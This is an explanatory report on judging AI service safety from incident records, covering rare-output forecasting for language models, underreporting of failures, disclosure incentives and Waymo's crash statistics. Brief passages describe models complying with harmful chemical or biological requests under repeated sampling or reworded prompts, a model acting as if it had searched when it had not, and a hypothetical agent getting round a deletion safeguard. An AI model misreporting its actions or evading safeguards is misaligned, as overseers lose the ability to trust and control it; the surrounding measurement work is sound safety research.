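Adding up the probabilities that each precursor would have led to an accident gives an estimate of how many accidents to expect. Suppose separate tests show that the agent service's safeguard against unapproved bulk deletions fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the safeguard stopped 200 attempts in two years, the expected number of deletions over that period is 0.2, or one every ten years. The service's record of no such deletions in those two years, taken alone, rules out only rates above 1.5 a year.

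The estimate depends on the safeguard's failure rate, and the operator would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show at 95% confidence that this rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. The estimate also covers only one path to the disaster. An agent that overwrote patient records one at a time would never trigger a safeguard against bulk deletion, so it would leave no precursors of this kind.

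### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

AI developers can look for some near misses without waiting for them to happen. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models. One of Meta's Llama models gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they sampled one answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

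Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such small probabilities to forecast what would happen with many more queries. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A developer estimates this for each test query, takes the ten highest values and uses extreme value theory to extrapolate from them.

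Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The most dangerous has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the tenth most dangerous, which is roughly the worst in a hundred, has one of 10^−9. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 9 to 6, when the number of queries grows tenfold. Under the method's power law, it should shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 10^−4, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 460. The developer can therefore forecast a realistic danger even though the most dangerous test query had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure.

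In the main tests, Jones and colleagues used automatically generated requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used as few as 100 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 86% were when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, so the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

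These tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and checked for a revealing keyword. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. But in every test the larger set of queries came from the same source as the smaller one and was at most 1,000 times its size. They did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt.

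Angell and colleagues estimated the probability that a model gives any harmful answer, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the model repeatedly. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside assessors could not use it on most commercial models.

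They also found that slightly rewording a request can greatly change the chance that a model answers it. One model had about a 1 in a million chance of answering a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but for one of 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%. An assessor who tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their reworded queries to forecast the worst probabilities in the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. The test was easy because they split the queries at random, so different wordings of the same request could appear in both groups.

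Newer methods estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) find prompts that produce fairly bad behaviour, search near those for worse, and multiply the probabilities of the stages. If each of four stages has a 10% chance, the final behaviour has a probability of 1 in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to a model's internals, so they could study GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the behaviours they studied were excessively long and repetitive answers, and the prompts were artificial strings of words. They say the results are for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

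In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) concentrate their samples on unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score for comparing such methods fairly when they estimate probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. The score can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

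In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI could forecast how often a new model would misbehave in real use. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the resulting rates with those after release. Across several GPT-5 models and about 1.3 million conversations, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates.

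The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and observed 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service, which better engineering might remove. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. But they were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half.

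An agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because its actions change files and other systems. Williams and colleagues simulated coding sessions by having another model, with access to a copy of the code, imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When a model was given a real session and a simulated one, it did no better than chance at identifying the real one. An operator could use a similar simulation to see what a new agent would do with a hospital's files without putting the files at risk.

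The simulation still needs enough tasks to include the rare failure. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The dangerous version of the agent service fails at this rate, so a simulation of that size would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure.

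## What is missing from a record the operator keeps itself?

A failure can be left out of an operator's published history at any of five stages. Suppose the AI agent deletes a hospital's patient records. Someone has to notice that the records are gone and recognise that the agent deleted them, rather than a clerk or a faulty disk. Staff then have to class the event as severe and enter it in the company's incident system, and managers have to decide to publish it.

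### From a failure to a published entry

The reporting probability, *r*, is the product of the chances that a failure gets through each stage, given that it got through any earlier ones. The figures in this table are invented.

| Stage | How a failure could drop out | Chance of getting through | Failures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Nobody opens the missing files for months | 80% | 80% |
| Recognised as the agent's failure | The hospital blames its own staff | 75% | 60% |
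| Classed as severe | Staff rate incidents by the number of customers affected | 80% | 48% |
| Reported internally | A support worker gives a refund and closes the ticket | 90% | 43% |
| Published | The company and the hospital agree to keep quiet | 70% | 30% |

No stage loses more than 30% of failures, but together the stages lose 70%. Most of these losses could happen without anyone trying to hide anything.

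Investigators for the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) found 299 harm events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, they then checked whether the hospitals' own systems had recorded these events. The hospitals answered questions about 266 of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Of these, 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems, and the investigators could not tell whether another 16% had been recorded. Staff had not considered 46% of the missing events to be harm, and another 18% were of a kind the hospital did not normally record.

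That left 94 events that the hospitals had definitely captured. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to outside authorities, and they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Fifteen is a small sample, but the investigators found that hospitals had failed both to capture some events and to report some of those they had captured.

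### Correcting the upper bound

The rule of three assumes that the operator publishes every failure. If a task has probability *p* of a severe failure, and each failure independently has probability *r* of publication, then the chance that a task leads to a published failure is *rp*. The chance of a clean record after *n* tasks is therefore (1 − *rp*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives *rp* ≈ 3/*n*, so the upper confidence bound is

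*p* ≈ 3/(*rn*)

If *r* is 0.3, the agent service's 10 million tasks provide as much evidence as 3 million fully reported ones. The bound rises from 3 to 10 severe failures per 10 million tasks, or from 1.5 to 5 a year. If *r* were 0.1, the bound would be 15 a year. An assessor who doesn't know *r* should use the lowest value they cannot rule out, and if that value is zero, the clean record gives no bound.

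The formula also assumes that whether one failure is published doesn't affect whether the next one is, which may be wrong if publication depends on company policy. If there is a 30% chance that the operator publishes every severe failure and a 70% chance that it publishes none, the average reporting probability is still 0.3, but the chance of a clean record never drops below 70%, however dangerous the service is. Even a century without a published failure would not rule out any failure rate at 95% confidence. An assessor could learn a lot about such an operator's policy from one published severe failure.

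### When dangerous operators report less

If operators publish every severe failure, two years with no reported failures favour a safe operator (one severe failure every ten years) over a dangerous one (one a year) by a likelihood ratio of about 6. If both kinds of operator publish only 30% of their failures, the ratio falls to 1.7. An assessor who started at even odds should then be 63% confident that the operator is safe, instead of 86%.

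The ratio falls further if the dangerous operator is also worse at reporting. If the safe operator publishes 90% of its severe failures and the dangerous one 10%, they would publish an average of 0.18 and 0.20 failures, respectively, over two years. The likelihood ratio is then 1.02, so a clean record is almost no evidence that the operator is safe. With reporting rates of 95% and 5%, the ratio would be 0.91, and a clean record would be slight evidence that the operator is dangerous.

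Poor prevention and incomplete reporting might go together, because a company that doesn't monitor its agent closely will fail to prevent some deletions and miss others entirely. An assessor needs a second source of information about the same events to judge how much reporting differs in practice.

### How many serious injuries do employers report?

Since 2015, American employers have had to report serious work injuries to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within 24 hours. The rule covers amputations, the loss of an eye and injuries that put a worker in hospital overnight. In *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2022) tested how well Michigan employers complied. They used workers' names, dates and types of injury to match employers' reports from 2016 to 2018 with records that the state's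 134 hospitals had sent to a separate system.

Together, the two sources listed 2,887 hospitalised workers. Employers had reported 1,260 of them (43.6%), and 36.2% of those with head injuries. Large companies were more likely to comply than small ones, and compliance did not improve significantly over the three years.

The true reporting rate may be lower still, because some injured workers were probably in neither source. The hospitals identified 2,238 workers, and employers had reported only 611 (27%) of them. If each source misses workers independently of the other, 27% is the better estimate of the reporting rate, and about 4,600 workers were hospitalised in total. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next.

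Swedish researchers applied the method to two national sources in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden*. Together, the sources contained 82,949 different injuries, and the researchers estimated that another 13,522 were in neither. Injuries to people in precarious jobs were 50% more likely to go unreported than injuries to people in standard jobs.

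Employers fail to report even many amputations, which they can hardly overlook. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance* (2018) cites a Massachusetts study that used insurance claims to identify 120 of the most serious cases, of which employers had reported 38 to OSHA. According to an OSHA evaluation it also cites, many small and medium-sized employers did not know about the reporting rule, and others chose not to report because they thought staying silent would cost them little. They may have been right, since the inspector general's auditors sampled 21 late reports and found 17 for which OSHA should have imposed a penalty under its own guidance.

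Workers often don't tell their employers about injuries. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 American studies, in which between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported injuries or illnesses to managers or compensation programmes. Workers said they feared the consequences, had no time, or saw injuries as part of the job.

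More severe cases were more likely to be reported. In one of the studies, 74% of workers with a diagnosed repetitive-strain condition had not claimed compensation, but the figure was only 25% among those who had missed more than a week of work. So an assessor should not apply a reporting rate for minor faults directly to disasters. But even records of deaths can be incomplete. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study, compared four registers of deaths at work and found strong indications that official and insurance registers had both missed cases.

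### Medicines and medical devices

Doctors report few of the harmful drug reactions they could report. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with reactions researchers had detected in other ways. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises their 43 estimates of the share of reactions that went unreported. The median was 94%, and the middle half lay between 82% and 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

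Later work shows that the rate can vary widely, even for reactions that can kill. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Only 4% had reached the national monitoring programme. At an Australian centre, staff had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. The agent service's bound is 37.5 severe failures a year if *r* is 0.04, and 2.1 if *r* is 0.716.

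These studies mostly measure whether doctors report problems with other companies' products. An AI operator may notice more problems than a doctor would, because it has automatic logs of what its agent did, but it also has more reason not to report them.

Medical device makers are closer to the agent service's operator, because they have to report on their own products. They must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes an analysis of 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% on time and 13.6% late, and the rest had missing or invalid dates. The late reports, most of which were more than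 six months old, included reports of 1,004 deaths.

The analysis covered only events that manufacturers eventually reported, so it can't show how many they never reported. It does show that the chance a failure has been reported depends on when someone checks. A customer who checks an operator's history in January may find no sign of a November failure that the operator will disclose in June. The last few months of any record are likely to be the least complete.

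Manufacturers can also file an event in the wrong category. Researchers used software to search the text of FDA reports and found that about 17% of events in which a patient died were filed as something other than a death (AHRQ PSNet, *Reporting of death in US Food and Drug Administration*). Counting only the reports marked "death" would miss these deaths, even though the manufacturers reported them.

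### TEPCO's false inspection records

Some operators falsify their records. In August 2002, Japan's nuclear regulator announced that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) appeared to have falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants in 29 cases, dating from the late 1980s and the 1990s. In several cases, TEPCO had not reported cracks that inspectors had found in the shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core. An engineer who had inspected one of the plants for General Electric had alerted the government in 2000.

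TEPCO had also cheated on a test of the containment at Fukushima Daiichi's first reactor in the early 1990s. The containment is the sealed structure that is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, and the test measures how quickly air leaks out of it. Staff pumped in extra air to make the leak look smaller.

TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection. But the corrected record was still incomplete. In 2007, TEPCO disclosed that control rods had slipped out of position in another Fukushima Daiichi reactor during a shutdown in November 1978, probably starting a chain reaction that lasted about seven and a half hours. For more than 28 years, anyone who counted unplanned chain reactions at TEPCO's plants would have left this one out.

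The driverless-car company Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account of a collision in 2023, and AI developers have disclosed some incidents months after they happened. Cases like these show that operators sometimes conceal failures, even in an industry as heavily inspected as nuclear power. We can't work out from them how often this happens, because nobody can count the failures that stayed hidden.

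### When the entry leaves out the type of failure

An operator may publish a failure but leave out details that an assessor needs. Salako and Muhammad studied this problem for a driverless car's safety monitor, which repeatedly decides whether to let the car carry on or to intervene. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger, but a basic log might record either mistake only as a "failure".

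The missing label matters because one type of mistake may be much more alarming than the other. Suppose a safe monitor makes one mistake in a million decisions and misses a danger only once in a billion, so nearly all its mistakes are false alarms. A dangerous monitor makes one mistake in 100,000 decisions, and its mistakes are half false alarms and half missed dangers. The dangerous monitor is 10 times as likely as the safe one to produce an unlabelled failure. If the assessor knows that the failure was a missed danger, that figure rises to 5,000.

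Salako and Muhammad used conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to measure the effect of not recording a mistake's type in the log. It had no effect while the monitor had made no mistakes, but a very large effect after one. In one example, a monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions and then failed once. An assessor who knew the type of failure needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. Under the same method, an assessor who didn't know the type needed about a thousandth as many.

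A fleet of 1,000 cars, each making ten decisions a second, would meet the shorter requirement after about 12 days of continuous driving and the longer one after about 32 years. An assessor with the less detailed log could therefore declare the monitor safe decades too early, while believing they had used the most cautious method available.

CBI's results are conservative only with respect to the evidence used in the calculation. When the log gives only a total, the calculation cannot account for the possibility that a safe monitor would almost never make this particular mistake. The example also depends on the assessor's belief that neither type of mistake can be rarer than one in a quadrillion (10^15) decisions. If the assessor could set a minimum rate only for the two types combined, no number of further successes would restore any confidence.

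When a record gives only the total number of failures, an assessor can repeat the calculation for every combination of failure types that fits the total and keep the lowest confidence. In the agent service's record, "one unintended deletion" could mean that a customer misunderstood a warning or that the agent got round the safeguard. A cautious assessor should assume the second until the operator says otherwise.

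Even a detailed log may not show whether an event was a failure. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the car may have avoided a crash or stopped for no reason. Engineers then have to work out what would have happened if the car had kept going, and Salako and Muhammad note that the answer depends on the model used. Their own calculations assume that every event is labeled correctly.

### Clean records by luck

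Some complete and honest records will show no severe failures just by chance. Suppose 20 operators each average one severe failure a year. Each has a 14% chance of going two years without one, so about three of them will probably have a clean record after two years. Those three will naturally mention it in their advertising, and the other 17 will leave their records out.

The average operator had two severe failures in two years, but a customer would need the records of all 20 operators to see that. A customer who sees only the three advertisements might conclude that severe failures are rare in the industry.

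Clean records like these three are still good evidence of safety. If we added two safe operators, each averaging one severe failure every ten years, to the 20 dangerous ones, we would expect about 1.6 of the safe operators and 2.7 of the dangerous ones to have two clean years. A clean record, with its usual likelihood ratio of 6, would therefore raise the probability that an operator is safe from 9% to about 38%. A customer who wrongly started at even odds would be 86% confident instead.

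### Choosing when the record begins

Letting an operator choose its own dates does more damage. Suppose an operator averages one severe failure a year and has run for ten years. A two-year period that a customer picks in advance has a 14% chance of being clean, but there is about an 82% chance that the ten years contain a clean stretch of at least two years. A safe operator, averaging one failure every ten years, is almost certain to have such a stretch.

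If the operator can choose which stretch to advertise, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, compared with 6 for a period fixed in advance. The same problem arises if an operator starts a new record after a bad incident, because the new record leaves out the failure that prompted it. "No severe incident since we rebuilt the system" may be a fair claim if the rebuilding changed the risk, but the customer still needs to know how many times the operator has rebuilt the system before.

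### Failures that end the record

A severe failure may put its operator out of business, so a later survey of the remaining companies will miss the worst cases. If 1,000 operators each average one severe failure every ten years, and each failure has a 90% chance of closing the company, about 407 would still be running after ten years. Even if every survivor published everything, their records would show about 41 severe failures in 4,070 years of combined operation, or one per century for each operator, which is a tenth of the true rate.

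An insurer can correct this by including the companies that closed, but nobody can do the same for a catastrophe that kills everyone who might have recorded it. However likely such events are, people who look back will always find that none has happened. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. If only survivors can read the record, its likelihood ratio is 1. Some philosophers disagree about how to apply the argument, because survivors are more likely to exist if the risk is low, and so may be entitled to count their own survival as evidence that it is.

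Most severe failures of an AI agent would leave plenty of witnesses, so the argument applies only to the most extreme ones, but a forecaster may worry about those most.

### Should customers treat silence as bad news?

Economists have a reason to expect operators to disclose their failures voluntarily. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that sellers will reveal what they know about quality if buyers assume the worst about those who keep quiet. Suppose operators have had zero, one, two or three severe failures, all equally common. Each operator can prove its number or say nothing:

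1. If nobody discloses, customers assume the average, which is 1.5 failures. The operators with none can do better by proving it.

2. Customers now assume that the silent operators average two failures, so those with one failure disclose it.

3. The average for those still silent rises to 2.5, so the operators with two failures disclose as well.

Only the operators with three failures have nothing to gain by disclosing their records, and customers correctly guess why they are silent. On this argument, a law that forces disclosure is unnecessary as long as customers are suspicious of operators that stay silent.

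The argument depends on customers knowing that every operator has a number to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that disclosure can be incomplete without this assumption. Suppose half the operators in the example have no count because they never looked for severe failures. If the operators with zero or one failure disclose, the silent group consists of those that never looked, which average 1.5 failures, and those that counted two or three, so its overall average is about 1.8. An operator that counted two or three would look worse if it disclosed them, so it stays silent, and customers treat it as having about 1.8.

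Operators can benefit from not looking for failures. An AI company that never searches its logs for harmful deletions can truthfully say it knows of none, whereas a search might find one that it would have to disclose or conceal. The agent service's claim of "no severe incident reported" could be true whether the service searched thoroughly and found nothing or never searched at all.

People are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. In an experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, published in 2021, one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The other player guessed the number. The guesser earned more for accuracy, and the first player earned more when the guess was high. In theory, the first player should reveal every number above 1. In practice, first players revealed high numbers but often withheld low ones,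 and many guessers were not sceptical enough when the first player said nothing.

Cinema audiences seem to make the same mistake. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 widely released films, some of which distributors had withheld from critics before opening. Withholding a film was associated with 10% to 30% more box-office revenue, and fans tended to be disappointed by the withheld films. This is only a correlation, but it would fit if some people don't realise why there are no reviews.

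The guessers in the experiment became more sceptical when they played repeatedly and learned the answer each time. Cinema-goers can find out within two hours whether a film is bad. But customers of an AI service may use it for years before a severe failure occurs, and if the operator conceals the failure, they may never learn that the operator's silence misled them.

### Reasons to trust the operator

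Operators usually know more about their own failures than anyone else does. Michigan's employers missed many injuries, but they also reported 649 hospitalised workers whom the hospital system had not identified. The US GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared reports of deaths involving medical devices from 1992 to 1995 and found about 5,000 that hospitals and other facilities had not reported, which the FDA knew about only because manufacturers had reported them. An assessor who ignored operators' reports would often have a worse record.

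Operators can also get better at noticing failures. Hospitals failed to capture 86% of patient safety events in a 2012 HHS study, according to TechTarget, compared with 49% in the later one. An AI operator has the further advantage of being able to search stored logs later for a kind of failure that nobody knew to look for at the time.

TEPCO lost its leaders and the use of all its reactors after hiding cracks, which must have cost it far more than reporting them would have. But whether such losses deter an operator depends on its chance of being caught. Say a company would lose $2 million in contracts if it disclosed a severe failure, and $50 million if someone discovered that it had hidden one. On average, hiding the failure would save the company money if the chance of discovery were below 4%.

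If the operator's logs were the only evidence that the agent had leaked a file, the chance of the leak becoming public might well be below 4%. It would be higher if outside auditors could read the logs, or if employees were willing to speak up, as the engineer in Japan did.

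## What have driverless-car operators' records shown?

Driverless cars have better exposure data than any other AI system in public use. Every operator can measure exposure in the same unit, miles driven. Someone outside the company usually notices a serious crash, and governments have counted human drivers' crashes for decades. American operators must report their crashes to the federal government, and Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, also publishes its mileage.

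### How many miles without a death?

In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet needs about 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before companies released the cars.

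Waymo has now almost reached that distance, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. But at least two people have died in crashes that involved its driverless cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit him. Neither death looks like Waymo's fault, but the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault. With two deaths, a fleet needs about 578 million miles to support the same claim.

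Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that the American rate in 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be 3.3 deaths on average in 271.3 million miles, and two or fewer about 37% of the time. So Waymo's record can't yet show whether its cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo itself says it has too few miles to test deaths separately.

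### How prior confidence changes the mileage

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) can shorten the test if the assessor has good evidence before it starts. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) imagine a company that aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor might be 90% confident that it has succeeded, for example because a simple, well-tested safety system backs up the learned software. That assessor needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as humans, while an assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

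One death changes these figures drastically. The right-hand column below applies the same methods to a record with one death in it.

| Method | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| Standard confidence bound | 275 million | 435 million |
| CBI, starting at 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| CBI, starting at 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |

The confident assessor now needs over 20 times as many miles, and more than three times as many as someone who used no prior, because the assessor never said how safe the cars would be if the company met its goal, only that they could not be safer than one death per quadrillion (10^15) miles. CBI assumes the worst case, which after a death is that limit. A death is about 10 million times more likely with cars no better than human drivers than with cars that safe. If the assessor had set the limit at one death per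 trillion miles, 920 million miles would be enough. Nobody can measure either limit, so a company that relies on CBI should expect an argument about the limit after its first death.

New software raises the required mileage further. Suppose one version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% confident that the next version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version needs to drive another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than the first version drove. Waymo combines the miles of all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few for each.

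### What companies have to report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. The order covers driverless systems and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. It applies to crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. For driver-assistance systems, companies must report only the more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, put someone in hospital or set off an airbag. Driverless operators must report minor crashes as well.

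NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting rules in its third amendment, which took effect in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash. Driverless operators no longer have to report minor crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage, and driver-assistance crashes no longer have to be reported just because a vehicle was towed. A fall in the number of reports after that date may therefore reflect the new rules rather than safer driving. The amendment also removed the postcode from the form, though Waymo notes that NHTSA restored it in September 2025.

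The order does not require companies to report mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal files alone. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, say that to their knowledge only Waymo has released the mileage and crash data that researchers need. NHTSA warns that reports may be unverified and that several may describe the same crash (*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, 2026).

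Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had to reduce 3,773 filings by driverless operators to 2,450 separate crashes suitable for study. Companies also fill in the reporting form differently. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise, a former rival owned by General Motors, entered "remote". Searching the 2021–2024 crashes for "none" would find 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

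The form has boxes for facts such as injuries and airbags, and a space where the operator describes the crash in its own words. Jang used a language model to read the descriptions and compared them with the boxes. In at least 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag went off, the description did not mention it. At least 237 of 512 descriptions left out the police, although the operator had named a police agency elsewhere on the form. The operators disclosed these facts in the boxes, but someone who read only the descriptions would have thought the crashes less serious.

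Before operators had enough crashes to compare, people often judged test cars by disengagements, the times when a human test driver took over. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn against treating a fall in disengagements as an improvement in safety. Disengagements may fall because test drivers trust the car more and pay less attention, or because an operator that wants a better figure tells them to take over less often. Operators have much less control over whether a crash happens or an airbag goes off than over disengagements.

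### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the crashes it reports to NHTSA by its mileage. It bases its human benchmark on police reports and traffic estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Crash rates vary within a city, so Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault, unless the car was parked.

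The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals include chance variation in Waymo's count but not uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
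| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These differences are large, and chance can't explain them. Errors in the benchmark are a bigger worry. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury and called the data "unequivocal". Removing the adjustment would lower that estimate to about 510, so the number of people who avoided injury is much less certain than the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes.

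The serious-injury figure needs no such adjustment, but it is based on only three crashes. Waymo uses the police report to confirm how serious an injury was, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report. If three more crashes turned out to belong in this category, the reduction would fall only from 95% to 90%.

Minor crashes are the most common and the hardest to compare with human drivers' crashes. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reports, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour, and few people would call the police about a bump like that. Waymo's page gives two figures for the share of human drivers' property-damage crashes that go unreported, 60% and 69.7%. The first implies 2.5 actual crashes for every reported one and the second implies 3.3, so using the second raises the human benchmark by about a third.

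### Outside studies and objections

Waymo employees wrote most of the research behind these figures, though journals have peer-reviewed it and Waymo publishes the data. The most useful outside check is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), took crashes from the federal files for 2021 to 2024, kept only those serious enough for a police report, and compared them with human drivers' crashes in the same places.

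Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. That rate is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, with an interval of about 60% to 76% that accounts only for chance variation in Waymo's 64 crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, where it had driven little. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistency over which crashes belong in police records.

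The researchers had to judge which crashes a human driver would have reported, and they kept 21.6%. Under Jang's written rules, 26.8% of a similar set of crashes would be kept. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, the reduction would be about 61% instead of 68%. The change is modest, and the IIHS result supports Waymo's general claim, although the mileage data still came from Waymo.

Insurance claims are another check, because the injured person or the owner of the other car makes the claim. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles that the insurer Swiss Re did with Waymo. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars alone don't explain its advantage.

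Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, points out that Waymo's total mileage was only about 0.004% of what Americans drive in a year. Waymo replies that the number of human-driven miles in the comparison hardly matters once it is large. It tested this with 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles, and the confidence interval was almost the same whether the human drivers had covered 100 million miles or many billions. Waymo is right about crashes that its cars have often enough to count, but its mileage is too low to assess deaths, as it concedes.

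A more serious objection is that the comparison uses the average human driver. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that this average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If they crashed half as often as the average driver, Waymo's reduction compared with them would still be about 90% for serious injuries and 64% for all injuries.

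Jacobs also reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's adjustment for location corrects for part of this difference. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

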